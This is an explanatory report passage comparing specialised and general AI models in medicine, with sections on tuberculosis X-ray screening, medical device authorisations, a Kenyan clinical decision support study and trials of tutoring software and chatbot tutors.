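Looking up facts in a patient's notes is a simpler job, and smaller general models can do it well. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, clearly beat the medical model MedGemma 27B. It also beat Gemma 3 27B, the general model MedGemma is based on, so Llama's larger size may explain the result better than its being a general model. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as the best 70-billion-parameter models.

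### The same model with and without medical training

A chatbot that beats a medical model is usually larger, built with newer methods and better trained in general. Researchers can find out what medical training adds by comparing a medical model with the general model it came from. Warner and colleagues did this as part of a test of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and combined the results into a "win rate" between 0 and 1.

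*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 1,089 published case reports. The models received each patient's details and images over about five rounds of dialogue, as a doctor might, and each diagnosis scored 0 if wrong, 1 if partly right and 2 if fully right. The table also includes the reasoning scores from the HIV study.

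| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues, win rate on checkable tasks (0 to 1) | 0.321 | 0.378 | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Yang and colleagues, diagnosis (0 to 2) | 0.435 | 0.485 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues, HIV reasoning (0 to 5) | – | – | 3.51 | 3.87 |

MedGemma did better in every comparison in the table, so medical training helps, but the gains are modest and a better general model can easily exceed them. In the case-report test, Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model as small as MedGemma 4B, scored 0.551, and GPT-5 scored 1.140. MedGemma 27B gave a fully correct diagnosis in 6.6% of cases, against 5.8% for Gemma 3 27B and 33.9% for GPT-5. MedGemma 27B had no advantage over Gemma 3 27B in kidney disease, neurology or radiology. In the wound study, Gemma 3 got 33.8% of the answers right, more than either version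 of MedGemma.

Other medical models show mixed gains. Baichuan M3 scored 0.568 on Warner and colleagues' open-ended tasks, compared with 0.516 for the Qwen3 model it came from, but scored slightly lower than that model on tasks with checkable answers. Warner and colleagues report a gain of 0.035 for AntAngelMed in their text but 0.002 in a table.

Such a gain can quickly lose its value when a newer general model appears, as happened with Baichuan-M2. On the checkable tasks, it scored 0.552, against 0.500 for the older general model it was built on, although part of that gain probably came from training it to reason step by step. A newer general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then scored 0.559 while using only about 3 billion parameters per token. Baichuan-M2 kept its lead on open-ended tasks, but losing its lead on the checkable ones would worry an investor who had paid for it.

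General models led in all of Warner and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3 Pro came first on checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones. Their developers have since replaced both models.

Training a small model on medical text is more useful to a hospital that can't send records to an outside company. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted models for German hospitals, where data protection rules favour small models that run on site. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model further on German medical web pages, then merged it with the original to restore its ability to follow instructions. Its average score on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 65.3%. A general 24-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% without adaptation, so adapting the smaller model closed about half the gap. The adapted models also sometimes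 mixed languages and gave longer answers, which could be a bigger problem for a busy doctor than a slightly lower test score.

### Photographs of the retina

With retinal photographs, the design of a test can reverse the result. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, tested whether models could detect diabetic eye disease and signs of glaucoma in ten public collections of photographs.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, which turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and left the encoders themselves unchanged. General encoders, trained on ordinary images, reached an average AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.667 for encoders trained on images of eyes. In another part, the researchers asked language models that accept images to answer yes or no. Medical models did better on this test, averaging 0.803 compared with 0.658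 for general ones.

The amount of data probably explains much of the first result. DINOv3, one of the general encoders, was trained on 1.7 billion images, and Stanford HAI estimates that medical imaging models have about a hundredth as much training data as general ones. The general encoder had not learned which visual features indicate disease, but the small classifier supplied that information. The general language models had no such classifier, so medical training helped them more. MedGemma 27B's AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.648 for Gemma 3 27B.

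The general encoders had their largest lead, 0.754 to 0.592, on photographs taken with a mobile device in Brazil. This matters for clinics that can't afford a desktop retinal camera. But the eye-specific encoders did better on one of the two collections from India that came from the same project.

Specialisation didn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. Restrepo and colleagues measured the average gap between the probability a model gave and how often the disease was present. Medical training cut this error from 0.57 to 0.19 for the 27-billion-parameter model, but a clinic could hardly plan appointments with risks that are off by an average of 19 percentage points. The general encoders with a classifier had an average error of 0.21. Nearly all the models did poorly on glaucoma. The medical language models had an AUROC of 0.868 on diabetic eye disease but only 0.656 on glaucoma.

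The general language models in this study were all freely available (Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-NeXT), so the medical models' advantage may not extend to the leading commercial chatbots.

### Resisting false suggestions

Accuracy on ordinary questions can hide a weakness that matters in a clinic. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions about medical images. A quarter of the questions were ordinary, and the rest contained a trap: an image that didn't match the question, a false assumption or an outright false claim.

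The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B answered 64.2% of questions correctly overall, while MedGemma 4B, which is specialised for medicine, answered only 27.0% correctly. Their scores were much closer on ordinary questions, at 65% and 51%, but on questions with a false assumption Qwen3-VL-4B scored 75% and MedGemma 4B scored 2%. The larger MedGemma 27B scored 57.1% overall, and its average rank was not significantly different from those of the best models. Even the top model, Qwen3-VL-8B, resisted outright false claims only 38% of the time.

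Cao and Peng warn that medical fine-tuning can create "an illusion of progress". Their MedGemma result doesn't prove this, because MedGemma could have inherited its weakness from Gemma 3, which they did not test. Their LLaVA results are better evidence, since LLaVA-Med scored 7.5% and its general relative LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.3%, but both models date from 2023. The study appeared in November 2026, yet the only commercial model it tested was GPT-4o from 2024, which scored 70.2% and which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

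### Using both kinds together

Developers can combine the two kinds. A general model can take a request in plain language, choose a suitable specialised program, run it and explain the result. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, has access to 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. SciToolAgent chooses among hundreds of tools in biology, chemistry and materials science, and it beat earlier agents by 10 to 20 percentage points on tasks that required several tools. Even a calculator is useful. Without one, the models in Warner and colleagues' tests averaged only 0.44 out of 1 on medical calculations.

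In a contest to design proteins that attach to the Nipah virus, only 99 of the 1,026 tested designs attached to their target. Nine of the tested designs were made with Mosaic, a method that combines several tools and relies on expert tuning, and eight of those attached. Nine designs are too few for a reliable success rate, and none of the 99 proteins neutralised its target. The result is still encouraging because general models could take over some of the expert's work of choosing and adjusting tools.

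A coding agent, a general model that writes and runs programs, can also build a specialised model. Given a hospital's table of past patients, it could write code to train a gradient-boosting model, test it on patients left out of training and revise it. The hospital would then need to run only the small model. Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, already gives one agent the role of machine learning engineer.

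Early agents were unreliable at this kind of technical work. On UnivEARTH, a 2025 set of 140 questions about satellite observations, agents answered only 33% correctly, and their code failed 58% of the time. Coding agents have since improved greatly. These agents lower f, the cost of building a specialised model, though the hospital must still supply the records.

Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs. To find medical pages among 428 million German documents, Doll and colleagues had Mixtral, a large general model, label about 260,000 of them, and three people checked a sample of 100. They then trained a 279-million-parameter classifier on the labels and ran it on the whole collection, which took about 400 hours of chip time. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so at an estimated two operations per parameter, it would have needed more than 40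 times as much computation. The classifier's medical labels matched Mixtral's 95% of the time, but it missed a fifth of the pages Mixtral had labelled medical, which is tolerable for collecting training text but would be far too many for a screening test.

A distilled model can also be too small for its job. The Finnish study included three models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The version with 70 billion parameters answered 94.8% of the questions correctly and the one with 32 billion answered 92.7%, so a hospital could choose the smaller of the two and cut computation by more than half with little loss of accuracy. But the version with 7 billion parameters answered only 50.4% correctly.

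Specialised models can also produce training data for other models. AlphaFold 3's developers trained it partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which they first filtered for quality. Such predictions have expanded the training sets of protein models from hundreds of thousands of structures to tens of millions. They can also pass on the first model's mistakes, so laboratory measurements remain necessary.

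### Matching the model to the data and the task

The type of data and the type of answer predict the winner better than the label "medical" does.

| Data and task | Best-supported choice | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Protein or DNA sequences, effect of a mutation | A small model that uses knowledge of the field | Few direct tests against general-purpose models |
| Tables of patient data, one outcome to predict | Gradient boosting or another simple model | Newer language models may catch up |
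| Medical images, one condition to detect, labelled examples available | A general image encoder with a small trained classifier | The best evidence covers only the retina |
| Written cases, open-ended advice | A leading general model | Tests on written cases may not predict results in a clinic |
| Medical text that must stay on a hospital's own computers | A small model, often one with extra medical training | A newer general model of the same size may do better |

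Specialised models do well when someone can state the question in advance and collect many examples with reliable answers, as with reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. A rural nurse needs a general model, perhaps one that can use a few specialised tools, because questions about a rash, a drug interaction and a difficult birth may all come up in the same afternoon.

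## Health: tuberculosis screening and the mismatch with disease burden

Tuberculosis screening is one of the clearest uses for a specialised model, and the need is large. *Bridging the analog divide*, a study of tuberculosis software, cites estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill with the disease in 2024 and 1.23 million died, although it is curable. Only about 78% of those who fell ill received treatment.

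Clinics miss many people with tuberculosis because they wait for patients to report a cough. A cough lasting over two weeks is the most common reason for referral, but more than 80% of people with the disease do not report one, and more than 60% report no cough at all. An X-ray can reveal tuberculosis in people who feel well, but many of the worst-affected countries have few radiologists to read the images.

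### From X-ray to laboratory test

After a radiographer takes a digital X-ray, the software gives it a score for signs of tuberculosis, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. It also produces a second image that marks the suspicious areas, according to *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray* by Malaysia's Ministry of Health. The screening programme chooses a threshold and, because a high score alone is not a diagnosis, refers everyone who scores above it for further tests, typically a molecular test for the bacterium's DNA in sputum.

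Two figures describe how well the software works at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease it clears. WHO's target for a triage tool is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 adults, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, with software that just meets this target:

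ill people flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

others flagged: 9,900 × 0.30 = 2,970

people sent for testing: 90 + 2,970 = 3,060

share of them who are ill: 90 ÷ 3,060 = 2.9%

The programme finds 90 of the 100 cases and avoids testing 6,940 people. But about 97% of the people it refers do not have tuberculosis, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. If only 0.5% of the adults were ill, the lowest level at which experts have proposed screening the general population, the software would find 45 cases among 3,030 referrals, or 1.5%.

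A higher threshold would mean fewer tests but more missed cases. The table compares the first threshold with an invented alternative. It uses a price of $8 per molecular test cartridge, about what the manufacturer has charged poorer countries since 2023.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 70% | 80% and 85% |
| Cases found | 90 | 80 |
| People tested | 3,060 | 1,565 |
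| Cost of cartridges | $24,480 | $12,520 |
| Cartridge cost per case found | $272 | $157 |

The lower threshold finds ten more cases but requires 1,495 more tests, or about $1,200 in cartridges for each extra case. A programme with plenty of cartridges should probably pay that, since an untreated patient may die and can infect others. A programme that runs out of cartridges every autumn might find more cases by using the higher threshold and screening more people. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, therefore treat the threshold as a decision for the health programme rather than a technical setting.

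The same threshold can also perform differently in different places. People who have had tuberculosis before, or who have chronic lung disease, may get high scores without having active tuberculosis. In older people and people with HIV, the disease may look unusual on an X-ray, so the software can miss it. Nguyen and colleagues report that WHO advises programmes to run a short local study before choosing a threshold. They also recommend repeating the study after any substantial software update.

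### The evidence behind the recommendation

WHO recommends this software conditionally and rates the certainty of the supporting evidence as low. For its original decision in 2021, WHO looked for independent evaluations that used X-rays the developers had not been able to train on, according to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. This guards against a common problem with benchmarks, in which a model scores well because it was trained on the test data.

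Three products had such evaluations at the time. *Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health* (Hailu and Haddad, 2025) lists the best-known products, CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR, as meeting WHO's accuracy criteria. As more products came on the market, WHO invited manufacturers in 2024 to submit theirs. FIND, a Geneva non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran them on its own collection of X-rays, and six met the standard, according to the statement republished by EATG.

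Qin and colleagues (2021) ran five such products on X-rays from 23,954 people who had come to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and had also had a molecular test. All five outperformed the local radiologists, and each could have halved the number of molecular tests while still finding more than 90% of cases. Only qXR and CAD4TB met WHO's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. About 15% of the people in this study had tuberculosis, so the same number of molecular tests would find far more cases than in the worked example.

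Showing that patients benefit is harder. In Malawi, MacPherson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by CAD4TB. Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with eight in the HIV-testing group and five under usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day with X-rays and 11 days with usual care. These results are promising, but they come from very few patients. The combined screening cost about $4,600 per year of healthy life gained, several times Malawi's annual output per person, so a health ministry with so little money could reasonably fund other things first.

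Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found little evidence on survival, relapse or long-term recovery. Costs per case found varied widely in economic studies from India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, depending on how many people a programme screened, what it paid for tests and how well its clinics worked. Licensing can also affect costs, because some vendors charge per X-ray and others per machine. A $10,000 annual licence would add $1 to the cost of each X-ray at a site that took 10,000 a year, and $10 at a site that took 1,000. Small rural clinics would therefore do better with a charge per X-ray.

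Many programmes do not use the software yet. *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, a survey of national programmes, found that 14 of the 42 countries that screened with X-rays used it, and only four used it for most of their screening. Another 15 had no plans to introduce it under their current national strategy. Interest was greater in the 15 countries with a high tuberculosis burden, where seven already used the software and only two had no plans to.

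Old equipment is one obstacle, because the software needs a digital image and many clinics still have X-ray machines that use film. These clinics could instead use tools that need no X-ray, such as phone apps that analyse coughs, but these are less reliable, and Nguyen and colleagues consider them to be at the pilot stage. The tools' accuracy varies widely, developers did many of the tests themselves, and many studies compared selected patients with selected healthy people, which tends to make a tool look better than it would be in ordinary screening.

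### Which patients the tools are for

The most complete record of medical AI products comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,094 of them (76.5%) under the agency's radiology panel. Cardiovascular medicine had 136, neurology 65, pathology nine, microbiology six, and obstetrics and gynaecology four. None were listed under a psychiatry panel, although some mental health tools may be listed under other specialties.

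Radiology's share of new authorisations may have started to shrink. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that it fell from 85.5% in 2020–22 to 77.5% in 2023–25, but Golshani and Joseph analysed the same list year by year and saw no sustained decline. The change in absolute numbers is clearer, with authorisations outside radiology tripling from 59 to 178 between the two periods.

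These counts are an imperfect measure of neglect. The FDA lists each authorisation separately, so a product can appear several times. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, merged repeat listings and still found a radiology share of 74.1%. Australia's much shorter list had a radiology share of 60.8%, and more than half of its entries were also on the American list. A bigger problem is that radiology is a method used for many conditions. A tuberculosis reader, a stroke detector and a program that sharpens scans of sprained knees all count as radiology. The 76.5% radiology share doesn't show that AI neglects any particular illness, but the tiny numbers in other categories suggest that patients whose conditions don't show up on a scan have few AI tools. Childbirth is a good example, since the disorders of mothers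 and newborns also receive less research than their burden would suggest.

Imaging attracts developers for several reasons. Hospitals digitised their scans early and store them in a common format, DICOM, so a developer can combine images from many hospitals and scanner brands. Radiologists have already described what most of the images show, which provides labels for training. The tasks are also easy to define, such as finding a bleed or measuring a tumour. By contrast, a developer who wants to predict which patients with depression will relapse must work with notes that doctors write in different ways, and may wait years to find out who relapsed.

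The industry's structure reinforces this because companies that make scanners can sell AI as an extra feature to hospitals they already supply. GE Healthcare has 93 authorised devices and Siemens Healthineers has 82, according to Stanford HAI. Lee and Youn found that the odds of a device being outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for large established companies.

Qure.ai, the Indian company that makes qXR, has eight devices on Stanford HAI's list, although tuberculosis is rare in the United States. This supports the idea that sales to richer hospitals help pay for tuberculosis software, but the list doesn't show how much those sales bring in.

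Children are poorly served even within radiology. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the 952 entries on the FDA's list in November 2024. Only 42 of them, or 4.4%, were specifically labelled for patients under 18, and only five distinct products were exclusively for children. The first of these reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device. Including the 102 entries labelled for all ages would raise the share to 15%, but none of those listed a registered clinical trial that could show whether the manufacturer had tested the device on children. Most entries did not mention age.

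Part of the problem is a shortage of training images, because doctors try to limit children's exposure to radiation. One research programme needed 16 years of records to assemble about 20,000 X-rays of newborns. Tuberculosis also tends to look different in children. They often have swollen lymph nodes or faint changes in the lungs, while adults more often have the cavities that the software is trained to recognise. WHO does not recommend the software for anyone under 15, although this group makes up about 12% of the people who fall ill with tuberculosis each year.

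### Few trials for authorised devices

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. In an analysis of 1,016 FDA authorisations up to December 2024, cited by Stanford HAI, only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from a randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, patients or clinics are randomly assigned to use the device or not, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from a difference between the groups.

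The approval route explains much of this. About 96% of the devices went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company mainly has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is reasonable for some products, such as software that produces a sharper image from the same scan, whose value can be proven in a laboratory. But the benefit of a screening tool depends on what doctors and patients do after they see the result.

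Hospitals can also learn from studies without randomisation. UC San Diego Health uses a model called COMPOSER to monitor more than 150 measurements per patient for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital system reported 17% fewer sepsis deaths in a study of 6,217 admissions. Deaths are a more useful measure than any accuracy score, but staffing, treatment or the mix of patients may also have changed over the same period.

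### Research on tuberculosis and the countries that have it

Researchers published fewer than ten papers a year on AI and tuberculosis before 2010, and 267 in 2024. *Global Research Trends and Insights on AI Usage in Tuberculosis* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,300 papers published since 2000 and concludes that the countries doing the most research are often not those with the most disease. American researchers contributed to 346 papers, though the United States has 2.9 new cases a year per 100,000 people. India had 228 papers and a rate of 195, and South Africa had 80 papers and a rate of 468.

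This comparison sets a country's total number of papers against a rate per person, which distorts the results for large and small countries in different ways. The neglect ratio instead compares a country's share of papers with its share of tuberculosis cases. The table uses WHO's approximate shares of the world's cases in 2023.

| Country | Share of papers | Share of cases | Neglect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
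| United States | 27% | 0.1% | More than 250 |
| China | 23% | 7% | 3.4 |
| South Africa | 6% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Pakistan | 5% | 6% | 0.8 |
| India | 18% | 26% | 0.7 |
| Indonesia | At most 4% | 10% | At most 0.4 |

The ratios are somewhat too high overall because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country. South Africa produces more than its share of this research, and the University of Cape Town published more of the papers than any other institution. India's shortfall is modest. Indonesia, which has about a tenth of the world's cases, and the Philippines, which has about 7%, are not among the ten most productive countries.

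An author's location also doesn't determine who benefits. A team in Boston may train its model on X-rays from Mumbai, and a clinic in Jakarta can buy software from Seoul. He and colleagues searched only English-language papers in a single database, so they probably missed some work from Indonesia and other countries where researchers publish in local journals. Their other main finding, that papers validating a technique far outnumbered papers reporting its use in clinics, may matter more to patients. As the Malawi trial shows, health ministries need studies of clinical use when they decide what to buy.

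### A general-purpose model in Kenyan clinics

Most people who visit a clinic come about something other than tuberculosis. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, introduced a program called AI Consult for these visits. It uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during the visit, and it runs inside the electronic record they already fill in. A green signal means the program has found no problem, a yellow one offers advice the clinician may ignore, and a red one warns of a possible danger the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician always makes the final decision.

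*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the AI Consult tool with colleagues who didn't, over 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If the effect held across all of Penda's clinics, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

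The effect on patients was much less clear. When staff followed up about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Most people with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool would have little effect on this measure. A trial would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points.

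There are also reasons to be cautious about the error rates. The reviewing doctors judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, which both had an interest in a good result. On the other hand, newer models do much better than GPT-4o on tests of medical advice. Penda and the non-profit PATH planned a randomised trial to measure the effect on patients directly.

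The study shows that a general model can help where hardly any specialised ones exist. It doesn't show that a general model could replace tuberculosis software, because AI Consult reads notes, not X-rays. Penda still had to do work to adapt the program, even though every clinic already had electronic records. Its engineers had to decide when the program should interrupt clinicians, and its managers had to coach them before many acted on the warnings. A clinic that keeps its records on paper would have much more work to do.

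### What happens after the score

Software that reads X-rays removes the shortage of people who can read them, but it can make other shortages worse. In the worked example, the programme has to test 3,060 people. A common type of molecular testing machine can process about 16 samples in a working day, so a clinic with one machine would need 191 working days, or about nine months. Somebody also has to collect the samples, maintain the machine and find the people who test positive.

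Many patients are lost between screening and cure. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 ill people, and the programme then loses a tenth of those remaining at each of four steps: giving a sample, getting a correct positive result, starting treatment and being cured. About 59 people are cured. Software that flagged all 100 would raise that to about 66. Keeping the existing software and halving the loss rate at each later step would raise it to about 73. The health ministry would therefore gain more from paying people to trace patients than from buying a better model.

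Treatment, the last step, may be the hardest. It usually takes six months of pills, which a clinic must keep in stock and a patient must keep taking after feeling better. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, fewer than 70% of treatments succeed worldwide. An X-ray program can't help a patient whose clinic has run out of drugs. To help people it flags who turn out to have another lung disease, it must have somewhere to send them.

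Hailu and Haddad draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of problem. They argue that political will, rather than technology, determines whether countries defeat diseases of poverty, and that the underuse of existing treatments is the best predictor of what will happen to AI. They don't test that prediction, and the history of tuberculosis suggests that political will and technology are harder to separate than their argument implies. A tool that is cheap and simple enough can make a weak health system's job easier. In March 2026, for instance, WHO (2026) recommended new tuberculosis tests that staff can run near where patients receive care, some of which may work with a tongue swab instead of sputum. If a patient can have an X-ray, a test and the first dose of treatment on the same day, far fewer people will drop out between those steps, and a programme could set a lower threshold on its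 software.

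## Education: tutoring software before and after chatbots

Tutoring is one of the most effective ways to help students who have fallen behind, but few schools can afford much of it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) and the cost of intensive programmes at several thousand dollars per student a year. An effect size in SD is the difference between two groups' average scores relative to how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

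The need is greatest in poorer countries. Roughly seven in ten children aged 10 in low- and middle-income countries can't understand a simple, age-appropriate text, according to World Bank figures cited in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). Developers have tried for decades to build specialised software that does part of a tutor's work, and since 2023 many have used general-purpose language models instead.

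### How a specialised tutor picks the next exercise

Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that the researchers Corbett and Anderson published in the mid-1990s. The program assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a given skill, such as adding fractions. It can't observe mastery directly, so it keeps a probability and revises it after each answer. The calculation needs four quantities:

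- prior knowledge (L), the probability that the student has already mastered the skill
- learning (T), the probability that a student who hasn't mastered it does so during one exercise
- slip (S), the probability that a student who has mastered it still answers wrongly
- guess (G), the probability that a student who hasn't mastered it still answers correctly

*Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the update rule. The program first revises L in the light of the answer, to a value M:

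after a correct answer: M = L(1 – S) ÷ [L(1 – S) + (1 – L)G]

after a wrong answer: M = LS ÷ [LS + (1 – L)(1 – G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

new L = M + (1 – M)T

Suppose L is 0.30, S is 0.10, G is 0.20 and T is 0.10, and the student answers correctly. She may have known the skill and not slipped, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or she may have guessed, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Therefore:

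M = 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66

new L = 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.69

A wrong answer would have left the estimate at about 0.15. Two more correct answers would raise it from 0.69 to 0.92 and then to 0.98. Once the estimate passes a threshold, such as 0.95, the program moves the student on to another skill or set of problems, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes.

This takes almost no computing power, and a teacher can check why the program made its choice. But the model is crude. It treats each skill separately, counts every answer as either right or wrong, and in its four-quantity form assumes that students never forget. Researchers are still extending it, and *StanBKT* (2026) includes a fifth quantity for forgetting.

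Neural versions replace the single probability with a list of numbers inside a neural network. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), such a network can learn on its own how skills are related, which the original method can't do. For instance, it might learn that students who master fractions also do better on ratios. But a teacher can't interpret these numbers as easily as a single probability. More accurate predictions of a student's next answer are also useful only if they lead to better teaching.

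*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured the effect of choosing exercises better in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Beginners rarely write correct code on the first try, often because of a typing error, so under standard knowledge tracing no student would have counted as having mastered anything. The researchers' program instead estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. Much of the evidence came from a language model, which judged how many serious attempts a student had made and how good the student's questions to the course's chatbot were. The program then simulated many possible sequences of exercises to choose the next exercise from four levels of difficulty.

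All 770 students in the analysis had the same lessons and chatbot. Half were randomly assigned a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and the other half an adaptive sequence. The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI. The difference can't be due to chatbot access, because both groups had it.

### Trials of specialised tutors

The largest American trial of a specialised tutor tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a curriculum that combines classroom teaching with software that tracks each student's skills. Researchers led by John Pane of the RAND Corporation randomly assigned schools to adopt it or keep their existing algebra course. IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Education, says that 54 high schools and 68 middle schools took part. In the first year, schools with the program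 scored no better than the others. In the second year, high schools with the program scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The estimate for middle schools was similar but could have been due to chance.

Different students took algebra each year, so the improvement didn't come from longer use by the same students. Teachers had probably learned to use the program better. But Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's logs and found that students often moved on without showing mastery and took units out of order, and that both were much more common in the second year, when the effect was larger. Teachers may have had good reasons to allow this, such as keeping a class together. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole gain to knowledge tracing when the gain grew as schools followed the program's rules less closely.

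Mindspark, tutoring software from the company Educational Initiatives, tests each student and sets work at that student's level. In public schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan, the average eighth-grader does maths at a fourth-grade level, and students in the same grade range from second-grade to eighth-grade level, so no single lesson can suit all of them.

For *Disrupting Education*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) held a lottery for free places at Mindspark centres in Delhi. After four and a half months, winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than losers in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi. These are large effects, but the software was only part of what winners received. Each 90-minute session combined 45 minutes of software with 45 minutes of small-group teaching, six days a week, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. Winners could therefore get up to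 nine extra hours of supervised study a week.

*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) tested a version that public schools could run themselves. Forty schools in Rajasthan, with about 6,500 students, replaced between a quarter and a half of their maths and Hindi lessons with sessions in a computer lab, where a locally hired assistant kept the machines working. After 18 months, these students were ahead of those in 40 comparison schools by 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi. Some schools had also added lesson time in the two subjects, but the effect was almost the same in grades where total time hadn't changed.

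However, students did no better on official school exams. More than 97% of the maths items that Mindspark gave to eighth-graders were below their grade level, while the exams tested eighth-grade work. A student who advances from fourth-grade to sixth-grade maths may therefore still fail the exam.

The Rajasthan programme cost about $41 per student in its first year, $37 in its second and $25 in its third. These figures assume a software licence of $2 a year, so at least 92% of the money went on computers, repairs, staff and training.

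### Trials of chatbot tutors

A language model can discuss a student's own mistake in ordinary language, which neither Cognitive Tutor nor Mindspark could do, but it can also do the student's work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, tested two versions of GPT-4 in high school maths classes in Turkey over four sessions. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without help. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the researchers' instructions to it.

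In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues ran an after-school programme for the World Bank in nine public schools in Benin City. Students, typically aged 15, worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers opened each session with a prepared prompt and kept students on task. After six weeks, students who had won a place by lottery scored higher than the comparison group, by 0.24 SD on the English questions in the study's test and by 0.21 SD on their school's regular English exam. The more widely quoted figure of 0.31 SD also counts questions about AI and digital skills, topics the comparison group had less reason to know.

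The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Copilot from that of up to 18 hours of supervised English practice. Also, 36% of students with a place and 50% of those without missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues corrected for this in two ways and still found positive effects. Their forecast that a full school year would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD is much less credible, because it assumes that later sessions would help as much as early ones. In Rajasthan, students with Mindspark were 0.22 SD ahead in maths after 18 months and only 0.24 SD ahead after 30 months.

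A trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra time. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes how teachers in 24 of 48 classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups had the same training. In the Gemini lessons, teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion after students had worked with the chatbot in pairs. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. The estimated gain was 0.26 SD, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

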